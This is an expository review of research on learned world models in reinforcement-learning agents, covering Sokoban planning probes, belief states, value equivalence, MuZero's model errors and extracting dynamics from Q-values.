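These experiments show that the values influence the agent's moves. They don't by themselves show that the agent evaluates what those moves will lead to, because a plain instruction to turn left would also send it left. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it also evaluates possible plans by predicting their consequences. Much of their evidence that the agent does this comes from individual examples. In one, the decoded plan initially sends a box down a short corridor, which would block the agent's way to another box. Within a few updates, the plan switches to a longer route that leaves the corridor open.

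#### More time to compute

If the agent improves its plan gradually, extra time should help. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of an episode, which gave it 15 additional updates. Over those updates, the decoded plans came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. With the extra time, the agent also solved more of the difficult levels.

The benefit was especially clear in 200 levels designed so that acting hastily leads to failure. Each starts with a box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, where the agent still has another box to move. The agent normally failed all of these levels, but it solved the vast majority when it had enough time standing still. Adding patterns for the correct plan to the agent's activations produced a similar improvement without the extra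 time.

Among versions of the agent saved over its first 50 million moves of training, those that benefited from standing still were also the ones from which probes could read a plan well. This is a correlation, but it fits with the results of the interventions.

### How a plan differs from the next frame

The decoded plan makes predictions about the environment. For example, a single row of squares might have the agent in square 1, a box in square 3 and a target in square 5. If the plan contains "right" as the push direction for squares 3 and 4, and "never" for the rest, an observer can tell that the box will end up in square 5.

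But the plan covers only what the agent intends to do. A forward predictor should also give the board that would follow a move to the left, even though that move isn't in the plan. The predicted path of the box depends on the agent's policy as well as the rules of the game. If the agent came to prefer longer routes, its plans would change even though the rules stayed the same.

The plan also doesn't specify when each move will happen. In a level with two boxes, the labels give a route for each box but not which one the agent will push first, so an observer can't reconstruct the boards in between. Bush and colleagues tested for timing directly by training probes on all of a layer's activations to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than ones trained on the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes.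 The agent apparently doesn't store its plan as a sequence of moves that a linear probe can read.

The missing predictions may not matter much for playing Sokoban. Predicting the next board is easy, since a move changes at most three squares. Seeing that a push will block a corridor 20 moves later is much harder, and the agent can encode that problem as a broken route without representing each board in between.

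### The rules inside the planner

Probes can't show how the agent builds its plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights of another Sokoban agent with the same basic architecture, trained on 10-by-10 boards. This agent's activations form 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. The paper found that 59 of them store parts of the plan. In one of these, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

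They checked this by erasing what selected channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing all 59 plan channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random set of 37 plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't explain the difference.

Changing the channels directly also gave better control than using probes. Editing the relevant channels redirected the agent's own movement 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for adding a probe's pattern. For boxes, the rates were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore detect a real plan in the network while relying on activations that don't drive behaviour.

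The weights connecting the channels contain some of the rules of the game. When the channel for pushing right is high on one square, the weights raise it on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Similar weights work backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop routes from crossing a wall. These numbers can then spread back along a dead-end route and erase it.

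Taufeeque and colleagues aptly describe these weights as part of a learned transition model, since they encode how each of the four directions changes a position, even for routes that the agent later abandons. This part of the agent most resembles a forward predictor, but it extends routes, often several at once and from both ends, rather than constructing a complete next board. The researchers found the same kind of weights in four other training runs. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 also enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level that required much longer routes than any it had trained on.

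The agent also compares routes differently from a planner that simulates each move. Each step in this version of the game loses the agent 0.1 points, so such a planner would subtract more for a longer route, but the numbers in the agent's plan channels don't fall with distance. The agent tends to choose shorter routes because they join up first and then suppress the alternatives. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

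The architecture makes these rules easier to learn because it applies the same weights at every square, as the convolutional model in the apple game did. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network and preliminary evidence in a small version of Pac-Man, but both games take place on grids. Their work leaves open whether an arbitrary agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

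### Beliefs about what is hidden

When part of the environment is hidden, the ideal memory is a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state in the light of everything the agent has observed and done. An agent that knows its belief state can choose the best action without remembering anything else. After an action a and a new observation o′, the belief b changes to

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

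Here T is the transition function, O is the probability of the observation in each state, and ∝ means rescaling the results to add up to 1. The sum predicts the environment's state after the action. Multiplying by O corrects that prediction using what the agent observed.

Suppose the robot has pressed right twice in the dark from cell 3. The sum gives probabilities of 0.81 for cell 5, 0.18 for cell 4 and 0.01 for cell 3. Suppose also that the dock, in cell 5, hums, and the robot hears a hum 80% of the time at the dock and 10% of the time elsewhere. If it hears nothing, we multiply the three probabilities by 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. After rescaling, cells 4 and 5 are equally likely, at 0.49 each. If it hears a hum, the probability that it is at the dock rises to 0.97.

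A network that updated its beliefs exactly, for every action and observation, would have to use the transition function. Finding belief states in agents trained by reward would therefore be evidence that they compute a forward step, though this step would predict hidden states and not necessarily observations.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, looked for such evidence in recurrent networks that learned the value of each action, a model-free method that doesn't use policy gradients. They used mazes and a mountain-hiking task with known dynamics, so they could calculate or approximate the correct beliefs. During training, the network's memory shared more and more information with the beliefs about variables that mattered to the task. It shared less with beliefs about irrelevant variables. Networks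 whose memories shared more information with the correct beliefs also tended to earn more reward.

The study measured mutual information, which picks up any statistical connection between two quantities, so it is sensitive but hard to interpret. Beliefs are a function of the agent's history, so a memory that stored the entire history would share as much information with them as possible without computing any probabilities. The loss of irrelevant information counts against this explanation, because a complete recording would keep everything. This loss suggests that training selects what is useful, but it doesn't establish that the network updates probabilities by the formula.

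Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. One of their tasks involves two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The correct belief depends only on how many times each machine has paid and failed to pay, so a win followed by a loss on one machine should leave the agent in the same state as a loss followed by a win on that machine. A network might still represent the two histories differently. A probe could then read the correct belief from the network's activations, but the belief would not determine the activations.

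Researchers trained one network to translate the agent's internal states into correct beliefs and another to translate beliefs back into states. They measured how accurate the translations were and whether acting on them earned as much reward as acting on the originals. Recurrent agents trained only by reward often played almost perfectly, yet their internal states did not match the correct beliefs well. Keeping needless distinctions barely lowers an agent's reward on the task it has practised, so training by reward does little to remove them.

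*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* would build part of the answer into the agent.

This 2026 proposal splits the memory into an estimate of the hidden state and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and passes both to the policy.

Kuo and colleagues instead trained the memory to predict the next observation and reward, and blocked the policy's gradients from reaching it, so that maximizing reward trained only the policy. Across a wide range of tasks, the resulting states matched the ideal beliefs more closely than those of agents trained by reward alone, even where both kinds of agent played optimally.

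The difference affected performance when an agent had to seek out information. In one task, one of ten slot machines pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount shows which machine pays 5. For example, a payment of 0.3 means it is the third. The agent has to accept a small loss at first to learn where the large reward is. In demanding tasks of this kind, only the agents trained to predict learned the best policy. They also did better in conditions that differed from their training.

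## Models that only have to get values right

A model's explicit training targets at every step can be the quantities a planner uses, mainly rewards and values, instead of observations. Such a model may be badly wrong about what comes next and still lead the planner to the best action. How wrong it can be depends on how many different values it has to get right.

### The Bellman update

Many planners rely on a calculation called the Bellman update. It starts from a function v that assigns a number to every state, which may be only a rough guess at the states' values. For a given policy, the update replaces the number for each state s with

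new v(s) = average of [r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)]

Here, a is an action the policy might choose, r(s, a) is its reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the next state. Repeating the update brings any starting function closer to the policy's true value function.

The environment's dynamics affect this calculation only through the average of v(s′). Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) used this fact to define value equivalence in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Two models are value equivalent for chosen sets of policies and functions if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets.

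Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for dropping off a parcel, after which a lift takes it to the north corridor. The discount factor is 0.9, and the value function v assigns 10 to both the north and south corridors. The update for the drop-off point is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A model that wrongly predicts the robot will end up in the south corridor produces the same update. The model is value equivalent to the environment for this function, although it always predicts the wrong next state.

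A second function, which gives the north corridor 4 and the south corridor 0, exposes the error. The correct update is now 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, but the model gives 1. If the lift can go only to these two places, the second function also determines the right answer, because a model that sends the robot north with probability q gives an update of 1 + 3.6q, which equals 4.6 only if q is 1. The first function could not reveal a mistake, because every q gives 10.

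### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of value-equivalent models. The true model always stays in the set because its updates are correct for every policy and function. Once all policies and functions are included, only the true model remains.

A finite number of functions is enough to reach that point. The update depends on v through an average, so a model that handles two functions correctly also handles any weighted combination of them. A new function therefore adds a constraint only if it isn't a combination of the earlier ones, and an environment with 20 states has at most 20 independent functions. Policies combine in a similar way, separately in each state. If there are five actions, five policies are enough to cover every possible policy, provided each one always takes a different action.

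With m independent policies and k independent functions, the number of dimensions in which the model's transition probabilities can still vary is at most

|S|(|S||A| − mk)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Take 20 states, 5 actions and m = 5. With no functions, the formula gives 2,000, one for each entry in the full table of transition probabilities. Ten functions reduce it to 1,000, and 20 reduce it to 0. Each function removes 100 dimensions because it adds one equation for each of the 100 pairs of state and action. The bound is slightly generous, since the probabilities for each pair must add up to 1, and 19 well-chosen functions would actually be enough.

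The number of policies matters just as much. With one policy instead of five, 20 functions still leave a bound of 1,600, because updates under one policy provide no information about actions it never takes. An agent that only has to get a few values right can therefore be wrong about most of its environment, but getting all of them right requires knowing the transition function exactly. Giving an agent more goals adds functions, which can make it possible to recover the dynamics from what the agent has learned.

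### When the best predictor picks the wrong action

A model that could represent any transition function could become value equivalent just by being trained to predict. The case for training on values instead depends on limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues show that when a model's capacity is limited, the parameters that give the best predictions may not make it value equivalent, even when other parameters would.

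The example has three states. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it enters state 1. From states 2 and 3, every action leads back to state 1, so those two states are equally good. From state 1, the agent chooses between actions a and b, and the better action is the one more likely to keep it there. For each action taken in state 1, the model is constrained to give states 1 and 3 the same probability of coming next.

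| | Chances of states 1, 2 and 3 after a | Chances of states 1, 2 and 3 after b | Action a planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Model with the best predictive fit | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Model fitted to values | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

The best-fitting predictor gets the chance of state 2 exactly right but has to split the remaining probability evenly. This halves the predicted chance of staying in state 1 after action a, so the planner chooses b. In the real environment, always choosing b earns an average of 0.625 per step, compared with 0.714 for always choosing a.

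The model fitted to values leads to the right choice, although it gives zero probability to an outcome that follows action a 40% of the time. Its log loss as a predictor would therefore be infinite.

Neither model is exactly value equivalent here, because the limitation rules out a probability of 0.6. If the true chances after action a were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the model in the last row would give exactly the right values for every policy. The best predictive fit would be the same as before, and the planner using it would still choose b.

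Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks. In Four Rooms, an agent crosses a grid with 68 states to reach a rewarding square, and its moves go in the intended direction 90% of the time. In Catch, which has 250 states, it moves a paddle under a falling ball. In the third task, it balances a pole on a cart. For each task, they recorded 1,000,000 transitions under random actions, then trained one model to predict the next state and another to match Bellman updates. They planned with each model and scored the resulting policies in the real environment.

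To limit capacity in the first two tasks, the researchers made each model predict through a small number of intermediate categories. The model assigned the current state to these categories, with some probability for each, and then predicted the next state from the category alone. When the functions to match were the true values of randomly generated policies, the models trained on updates did better at every capacity shown, over 30 runs, and the gap was largest under the tightest limits. These models also did much better with neural networks on the cart-pole task, where the functions were five random networks that the researchers redrew at every training step.

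This fits the advantage that Freeman and colleagues found for small reward-trained models of a swinging pole. Grimm and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, because both kinds of model learned from the same data. Their comparison doesn't show that a predictor with ample capacity would do worse.

### Correct values from impossible moves

Requiring correct updates for all functions is stricter than planning needs, since most functions are not the value of any policy. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) therefore require only that each policy in a chosen set have the same value function in the model as in the environment. Even when the set includes every policy, many different models can meet this requirement, and any policy that is optimal in one of them is also optimal in the environment.

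The five-cell corridor shows how wrong dynamics can produce correct values. In the real corridor, pressing right in cell 4 takes the robot to cell 5 with probability 0.9 and never sends it back to cell 3. A model could instead put the probability of reaching cell 5 at 0.947 and send the robot back to cell 3 the rest of the time. Cell 3 is worth less than cell 4, but the higher chance of reaching cell 5 makes up for the difference. For a robot that presses right until it reaches the dock, cell 4 is worth 0.89 in both the model and the real corridor.

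The mistake shows up under another policy. If the robot always presses left in cell 3, it can never reach the dock from there, so cell 3 is worth nothing. The model now gives cell 4 a value of 0.85, while the true value is still 0.89.

In other environments, errors can balance out for every policy. Grimm and colleagues trained models of Four Rooms until all policies had the right values, then followed the best policy inside one of them. The agent made many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow. Grimm and colleagues also prove that if some part of the state, such as the background of an image, never affects the value of any policy, the model can give that part any behaviour.

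A model can be wrong about where an action leads and still be sufficient for perfect planning on its task, which is the strongest argument that a useful model need not predict accurately. But the guarantee requires the model to have correct values for every deterministic policy. If even one policy is left out, it might be the only optimal one, and the model might undervalue it.

Real agents may lack the capacity to learn even a model that gets values exactly right. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, consider an agent that has to settle for approximately correct values. In their example, the environment consists of many separate parts that run simultaneously, and the nth part gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. The hundredth part gives at most 0.01, so an agent may do well enough without learning how it works. Their algorithm uses information theory to choose a simplified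 target for the agent to learn, balancing the information required against the reward the agent could lose through the simplification. They prove an upper bound on the total reward the agent loses while learning.

### How MuZero plans without predicting pictures

MuZero is the best-known agent whose model has to get only planning quantities right. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three connected networks:

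- The representation network turns past observations, such as recent screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and outputs a reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy, the latter being a set of probabilities for the next action.

To choose a move, MuZero runs the dynamics network on many possible sequences of actions. This search uses 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. MuZero then favours the actions that the search tried most often.

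Training starts from a recorded stretch of play. The representation network encodes the first observation, and the dynamics network runs forward for five steps using the actions the agent really took. The loss adds up three errors at each step:

loss = Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error]

Training moves the predicted reward toward the reward the agent received, and the predicted policy toward the distribution of actions that the search recommended at that point. The target for the value is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the rewards over the next several steps plus a later value estimate from the search. A small extra term discourages large weights. No term compares a hidden state with a later observation, and nothing requires the hidden state to match the true state of the game.

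MuZero slightly outperformed its predecessor, AlphaZero, in Go and matched it in chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero plans with the actual rules. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent, which was model-free. In Go, MuZero still matched a search that used the actual rules when it had 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training.

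That last result suggests that the model captures the rules of Go well enough for deep search. In Atari, more search helped much less and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the model is less accurate there.

### Where MuZero's model fails

A loss based on values doesn't guarantee correct values. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far MuZero's model falls short. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole for 100,000 steps, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander for 1 million steps, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000 steps. In each task, they started from states the agent normally visits, ran the same sequence of actions in the model and the real environment, and compared the total discounted reward.

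The first test used the agent's own policy, which had generated the training data. The error was close to zero for one or a few steps but grew steadily with the length of the sequence, even within the 5 or 10 steps that the model was run forward in training. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy on which it should have been most accurate.

They then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. This happened in all three tasks and at every stage of training they examined.

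A model can help improve an agent's policy only if it recognises behaviour better than what the agent currently does. To test this, He and colleagues used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but less obvious in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the rewards of different policies to diverge.

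*Proper Value Equivalence* helps explain this. It shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces a bound on the model's value errors, but only for the agent's current policy. The guarantee of optimal planning requires the model to get values right for all deterministic policies. Adding a loss for the values of the agent's past policies raised MuZero's median score across the 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount.

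The grid-world model that was accurate only for moves down and right had a similar weakness. In both cases, the agent's behaviour determined which parts of the environment the model learned. MuZero's model has an explicit target at every step, so having a single reward per episode can't be the only cause of the weakness.

### How the search compensates

MuZero succeeds partly because its search mostly avoids unfamiliar actions. At each point in the search, it picks the action with the highest value of

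Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found so far for the action, and P, the policy prior, is the probability that the prediction network gives the action. N is the number of times the search has tried any action from this point, n is the number of times it has tried this one, and c is about 1.25.

Suppose there are two actions: a familiar one with a Q of 0.6 and an unfamiliar one that is untried, so its Q counts as 0. If the prior gives them equal probability, the search tries the unfamiliar action on the fourth simulation. If the prior gives the unfamiliar action only 1%, its score after 50 simulations is 0.09, so a 50-simulation search never tries it, and even a wildly optimistic prediction about it would do no harm.

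He and colleagues tested this by replacing the prior with equal probabilities. They also replaced MuZero's value estimates with the results of random play inside the model, so that the outcome would depend on the model itself. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, search without the prior failed completely. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search using the real environment's dynamics. With the prior restored, planning improved on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. They confirmed through measurements in Cart Pole that the prior led the search to sequences whose rewards the model predicted more accurately.

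Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, gave trained MuZero agents a search that expands every action in turn and picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed even when the search used a perfect simulator, so the value estimates, as well as the model, must have been wrong for actions the agent rarely takes.

Their other experiments show that MuZero's model helps most during training. On a scale where an untrained agent scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100%, agents that looked only one step ahead during training, and didn't search when tested, reached a median of 46.7% across eight tasks. Agents that searched fully during training but not when tested reached 90.3%, so by the end of training the policy had learned most of what search provided. The exceptions were Go on a small board, where these agents reached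 only 55.5%, and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link arm, where they reached 32.6%.

Averaging also helps protect the search from errors in the model's value estimates. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found that in Go these estimates became less accurate as the model ran further ahead, but some were too high and others too low. MuZero's search averages the values along each branch, so many of these errors cancel. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range anyway. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, agents played worse once the search used thousands of simulations.

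Jinke He and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the agent a more powerful way to represent values and policies, and less by enabling planning. This is speculation, and the results in Go are evidence against it holding everywhere. But it would explain how an agent can play so well with a model that can't reliably evaluate unfamiliar behaviour.

### Reading observations from the hidden state

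MuZero's hidden states may contain information about observations that its loss did not require. Guei and colleagues looked for this information by training MuZero on five games with an added decoder, a network that reconstructs observations from hidden states. In Go and the board game Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps of simulated play and became blurry by step 20. In three Atari games, the decoded images were worse, especially for small moving objects, and they deteriorated badly beyond the five steps used in training.

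This shows that adding a requirement to predict observations changes playing strength rather little. The agent scored 359 with a decoder and 383 without one in Breakout, and 4,529 with a decoder and 3,733 without one in Ms. Pacman. The experiment doesn't show what an ordinary MuZero agent would have learned, because the decoder's loss also trained the rest of the model.

Hamrick and colleagues got a similar result on five tasks. Adding a loss for predicting observations left final scores about the same, although agents began improving sooner on four of the tasks. The loss had a larger effect in Acrobot on agents that used search only to compute training targets, which earned almost no reward without it but began to learn once it was added. Predicting observations made the model more accurate, which mattered most where the ordinary loss had left the model too inaccurate for the agent to learn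 from.

### Predicting an internal code

A model can also learn to predict its own internal representation of the next observation. In joint-embedding methods, an encoder turns the current and next observations into codes, and a predictor learns to predict the second code from the first code and the action. Researchers call any method that predicts the model's own future codes self-predictive.

Predicting the encoder's next code is usually a stricter target than matching values. The corridor model in which the robot sometimes slides from cell 4 back to cell 3 gives the right values for one policy. But if the encoder gives each cell its own code, the predicted code is wrong whenever the model predicts cell 3, and a self-predictive loss penalises that error regardless of the two cells' values. This target is still less strict than predicting observations, because the encoder can discard the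 texture of the walls.

How much of the next observation such a model can predict depends on what the encoder keeps. Combining self-prediction with MuZero's loss helps prevent the useless constant code that Zhu describes, because a constant code can't predict rewards that differ between states.

Guei and colleagues added a consistency loss that compares the hidden state the dynamics network reaches after several steps with the one the representation network computes from the real observation at that step. In Breakout, this loss made the decoded images markedly clearer. The average score across four settings of the decoder's loss rose from 350 to 371, although the score fell in one setting. In Go, the consistency loss had a negligible effect on the decoded boards and no consistent effect on playing strength. Training a model to predict its own hidden states can therefore make it more informative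 about observations without reliably improving the agent's performance.

The Zenke Lab's Dreamer-CDP and Islam and Huber's models, both from 2026, rely more heavily on internal prediction. He and colleagues expect that losses based on reconstruction or on consistent internal states may help a model generalise when data is scarce, because they supply more information per step than rewards and values. They did not test models trained this way on unfamiliar policies. Doing so would show whether internal prediction fixes the weakness they found in MuZero, or whether a model also needs experience of the actions its agent avoids.

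## Recovering the environment from the values an agent has learned

Grimm and colleagues proved that the more value calculations a model has to get right, the fewer models remain possible. An agent trained on many goals learns a separate set of values for each one, so together its values may be compatible with only one transition function. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens and gives a method for extracting that function. The agents in the paper are model-free and learn action values, written Q. An action value is the total discounted reward expected from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy for a given goal.

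### One equation for each goal

As in the Bellman update, the value of taking action a in state s under goal g is an average over the possible next states s′:

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r_g(s′) + γ V_g(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability, r_g(s′) is the reward for landing in s′ under goal g, and V_g(s′) is the average of the action values in s′, weighted by each action's probability under the policy. Anyone who has the agent's action values, policies and reward functions can therefore calculate everything in the square brackets, which leaves only the transition probabilities unknown.

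Letcher and colleagues put the bracketed numbers in a table M, with a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state. For any one state and action, the equations for all the goals then combine into

M P = Q

where P lists the unknown probabilities and Q lists the action values, one per goal. Reinforcement learning normally starts with an environment and finds Q. Here Q is given and the task is to solve for P.

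For example, a delivery robot might work in a building with three rooms, A, B and C. It can walk to any room in one step, or ride an old lift that takes it to a random room. It gets a reward of 1 for arriving in the goal room, which ends the attempt, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot can walk straight to the goal from any other room, so those rooms have a value of 1. Landing in the goal room is therefore worth 1, and landing elsewhere is worth 0.9.

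Suppose that for a robot starting in room A, the lift goes to A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (A ride that ends back in A counts as an arrival there.) An observer who doesn't know these probabilities looks up the value of riding the lift when the goal is A, and finds 0.95:

1·p_A + 0.9·p_B + 0.9·p_C = 0.95

Since the probabilities add up to 1, p_A must be 0.5. But the equation doesn't determine how the remaining 0.5 is split between B and C. It would still hold if the lift never went to B, or if it never went to C.

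If the robot has also learned to reach B, the observer has a second equation:

0.9·p_A + 1·p_B + 0.9·p_C = 0.93

Now p_B must be 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for p_C. The observer needs only two goals for three rooms, instead of three, because the probabilities add up to 1.

The trained robot never rides the lift, because walking is always worth more. We can still work out where the lift goes from the robot's action values, provided it tried the lift often enough in training to learn them accurately. The values must be quite accurate, because in this example an error of 0.01 in the lift's value for goal A shifts the estimate of p_A by 0.1. Letcher and colleagues prove that, in general, the error in P is at most proportional to the error in Q. The multiplier is large when different next states are worth nearly the same under the goals.

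### Fitting a model to fixed values

In larger environments, writing out and solving all the equations is impractical. Letcher and colleagues instead use P-learning, which starts with a candidate model and gradually adjusts it to fit the agent's values. In a small environment, each step is

P ← P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q)

MP is the list of action values that the candidate model implies, so MP − Q is the mismatch with the values the agent learned. Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, and α is a small step size. P-learning keeps the learned values fixed and adjusts the model to fit them, whereas Q-learning, the family of methods that trained these agents, adjusts the values to fit the environment.

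For large environments, a neural network represents the candidate model. The procedure samples goals, states and actions, draws next states from the candidate model and checks whether the agent's values are consistent with those next states. It needs no new experience from the real environment.

If the goals don't settle the answer, P-learning still returns one. Letcher and colleagues prove that the result is

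P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

P₀ is the initial guess, I is the identity matrix and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which replaces the inverse when M has none. The term M⁺Q comes from the agent's values, and the rest comes from the initial guess. The guess has no effect when there are enough goals for M⁺M to equal I; otherwise, P-learning returns the solution closest to the guess.

In the lift example with only goal A, a guess of one third for each room leads to 0.340, 0.339 and 0.339. These numbers satisfy the equation but add up to 1.018, so they aren't valid probabilities. A variant that restores valid probabilities after each step gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With a guess of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it gives 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. Only the 0.5 comes from the robot. An observer can't tell this from the model alone and has to check M to learn which parts to trust.

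### How many goals are enough

In a deterministic environment, each action leads to a single next state. The observer can identify it by finding the state whose column in M equals the action values in Q, as long as no two states have identical columns.

One goal can be enough to recover the environment, but not every goal is. If the robot's only goal is room A, landing in B and landing in C are both worth 0.9, so a lift worth 0.9 could go to either. The same problem arises in any maze that rewards only arrival, because cells at the same distance from the goal have the same value. If the robot also receives a penalty of 0.03 for entering B and 0.05 for entering C, landing in A, B and C is worth 1, 0.87 and 0.85, so a lift worth 0.85 must go to C. Letcher and colleagues prove that a single goal suffices for almost every reward function, meaning that rewards drawn at random from a continuous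 range fail with probability zero.

This result depends on knowing that the environment is deterministic. A lift worth 0.87 might always go to B, or it might go to A 13% of the time and to C otherwise. We can't tell these lifts apart from the values for one goal.

Approximate values can still give a perfect answer in the deterministic case. Let Δ be the smallest difference between two columns of M, added up over the goals, and let m be the number of actions. Matching finds every outcome correctly if the errors in the action values, added up over the goals, stay below

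Δ / (2(1 + γm))

The printed theorem multiplies by 1 + γm instead of dividing by it, but the proof gives the version above. For the robot with four actions and room costs of 0.03 and 0.05, the limit is about 0.002.

*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) had already proposed inferring the dynamics from a single converged value function. Letcher and colleagues object that this method covers only deterministic environments and relies on an assumption about how values vary between states that rarely holds in practice.

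In a stochastic environment, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. The goals must also span the states, meaning that no state's rewards across the goals can be a weighted combination of the other states' rewards. Making each state a goal satisfies both conditions. Recovery can then fail only in exceptional cases. Letcher and colleagues construct a three-state example in which recovery fails only when the discount γ is exactly 1/√2, about 0.71.

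Fewer goals are enough when each action has only a few possible outcomes. If each action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 generic goals are enough when the observer knows which states those are, and 2N − 1 are enough otherwise. This explains why one table of values was enough to find the slip rate in the five-cell corridor, where a press to the right from cell 4 could lead only to cell 4 or cell 5.

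Learning about one goal under many policies or discount factors can't replace learning about several goals, because actions with different outcomes can still have the same values. Suppose a robot can never leave whichever of three rooms it enters, and the rooms give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 at every step. An action that leads to each room a third of the time has the same value as one that always leads to the room with reward 2, under every discount factor and policy.

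Continuous environments are harder, because no finite list of goals can include every state. For a deterministic environment where the agent receives a reward for coming within a set distance of a target, the main guarantee requires targets throughout the state space and slightly beyond it. Letcher and colleagues have no proof for continuous stochastic environments in which the policy depends on the goal.

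### Tests in a grid of four rooms

Letcher and colleagues tested the finite case on three versions of the 68-cell FourRooms grid. They trained the agents with PQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and then extracted a model. They used the model to plan for two tasks the agent had never trained on, and ran the plans in the real grid. In each task, the agent had to reach a target while avoiding certain cells that ended the attempt without reward.

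| Version | What a move does | Goals used | What the extraction took for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Goes the chosen way | 1 | Each action has one outcome |
| Windy | Goes the chosen way half the time and to either side a quarter of the time each | 4 | The agent stays put or enters a neighbouring cell |
| Teleporting | Goes the chosen way, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Only that the probabilities are valid |

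The plans were optimal in the deterministic version, within about 1% of optimal in the windy one and within about 0.1% in the teleporting one. The first two results agree with the theory. In the deterministic version, the researchers gave every cell its own random penalty during training so that one goal would be enough. In the windy version, limiting the outcomes to five known cells reduced the number of goals needed to four.

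The teleporting result goes beyond the theory, which guarantees recovery only with 68 goals. But one of the two test tasks makes all four teleporting cells unsafe, so a good plan avoids them and would work even if the model had their destinations wrong. Most other moves in this version have a single outcome, which probably makes them easier to recover.

An earlier poster from the project, *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, reports that 40 goals gave a perfect model of a FourRooms grid of the same size. Planning with the model extracted from 35 goals led to suboptimal behaviour, and with 30 goals to dangerous behaviour. An early draft, Letcher, Richardson and Foerster's *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, describes that grid as deterministic. The random penalties and the matching method, neither of which changes how the grid works, therefore probably account for much of the later drop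 from 40 goals to one.

### An arm that learned velocity from positions

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, whose state consists of two angles and two angular velocities. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to bring the fingertip to four points, each one unit from the base, and rewarded them only for getting within 0.2 of the target. Four goals are far fewer than the theory for continuous environments requires. The agents also trained with hindsight experience replay, which in its usual form treats positions the arm happened to reach as extra goals, so they may have learned about more than four, but the extraction used only the values for the original four.

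The learned action values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Part of that accuracy may come from the candidate model's starting point, a prediction of almost no change, which is a fair guess if the arm moves little in one step.

Planning is a better test, because a model in which nothing moves is useless for planning. The researchers trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model and ran them on the real arm. The policies were close to optimal on three new goals: stretching the fingertip twice as far as any training target, holding a particular pair of joint angles, and reaching an angular velocity of 2 in both joints. The agent's rewards had never depended on velocity, and the researchers had fitted the model only at velocities between −1 and 1.

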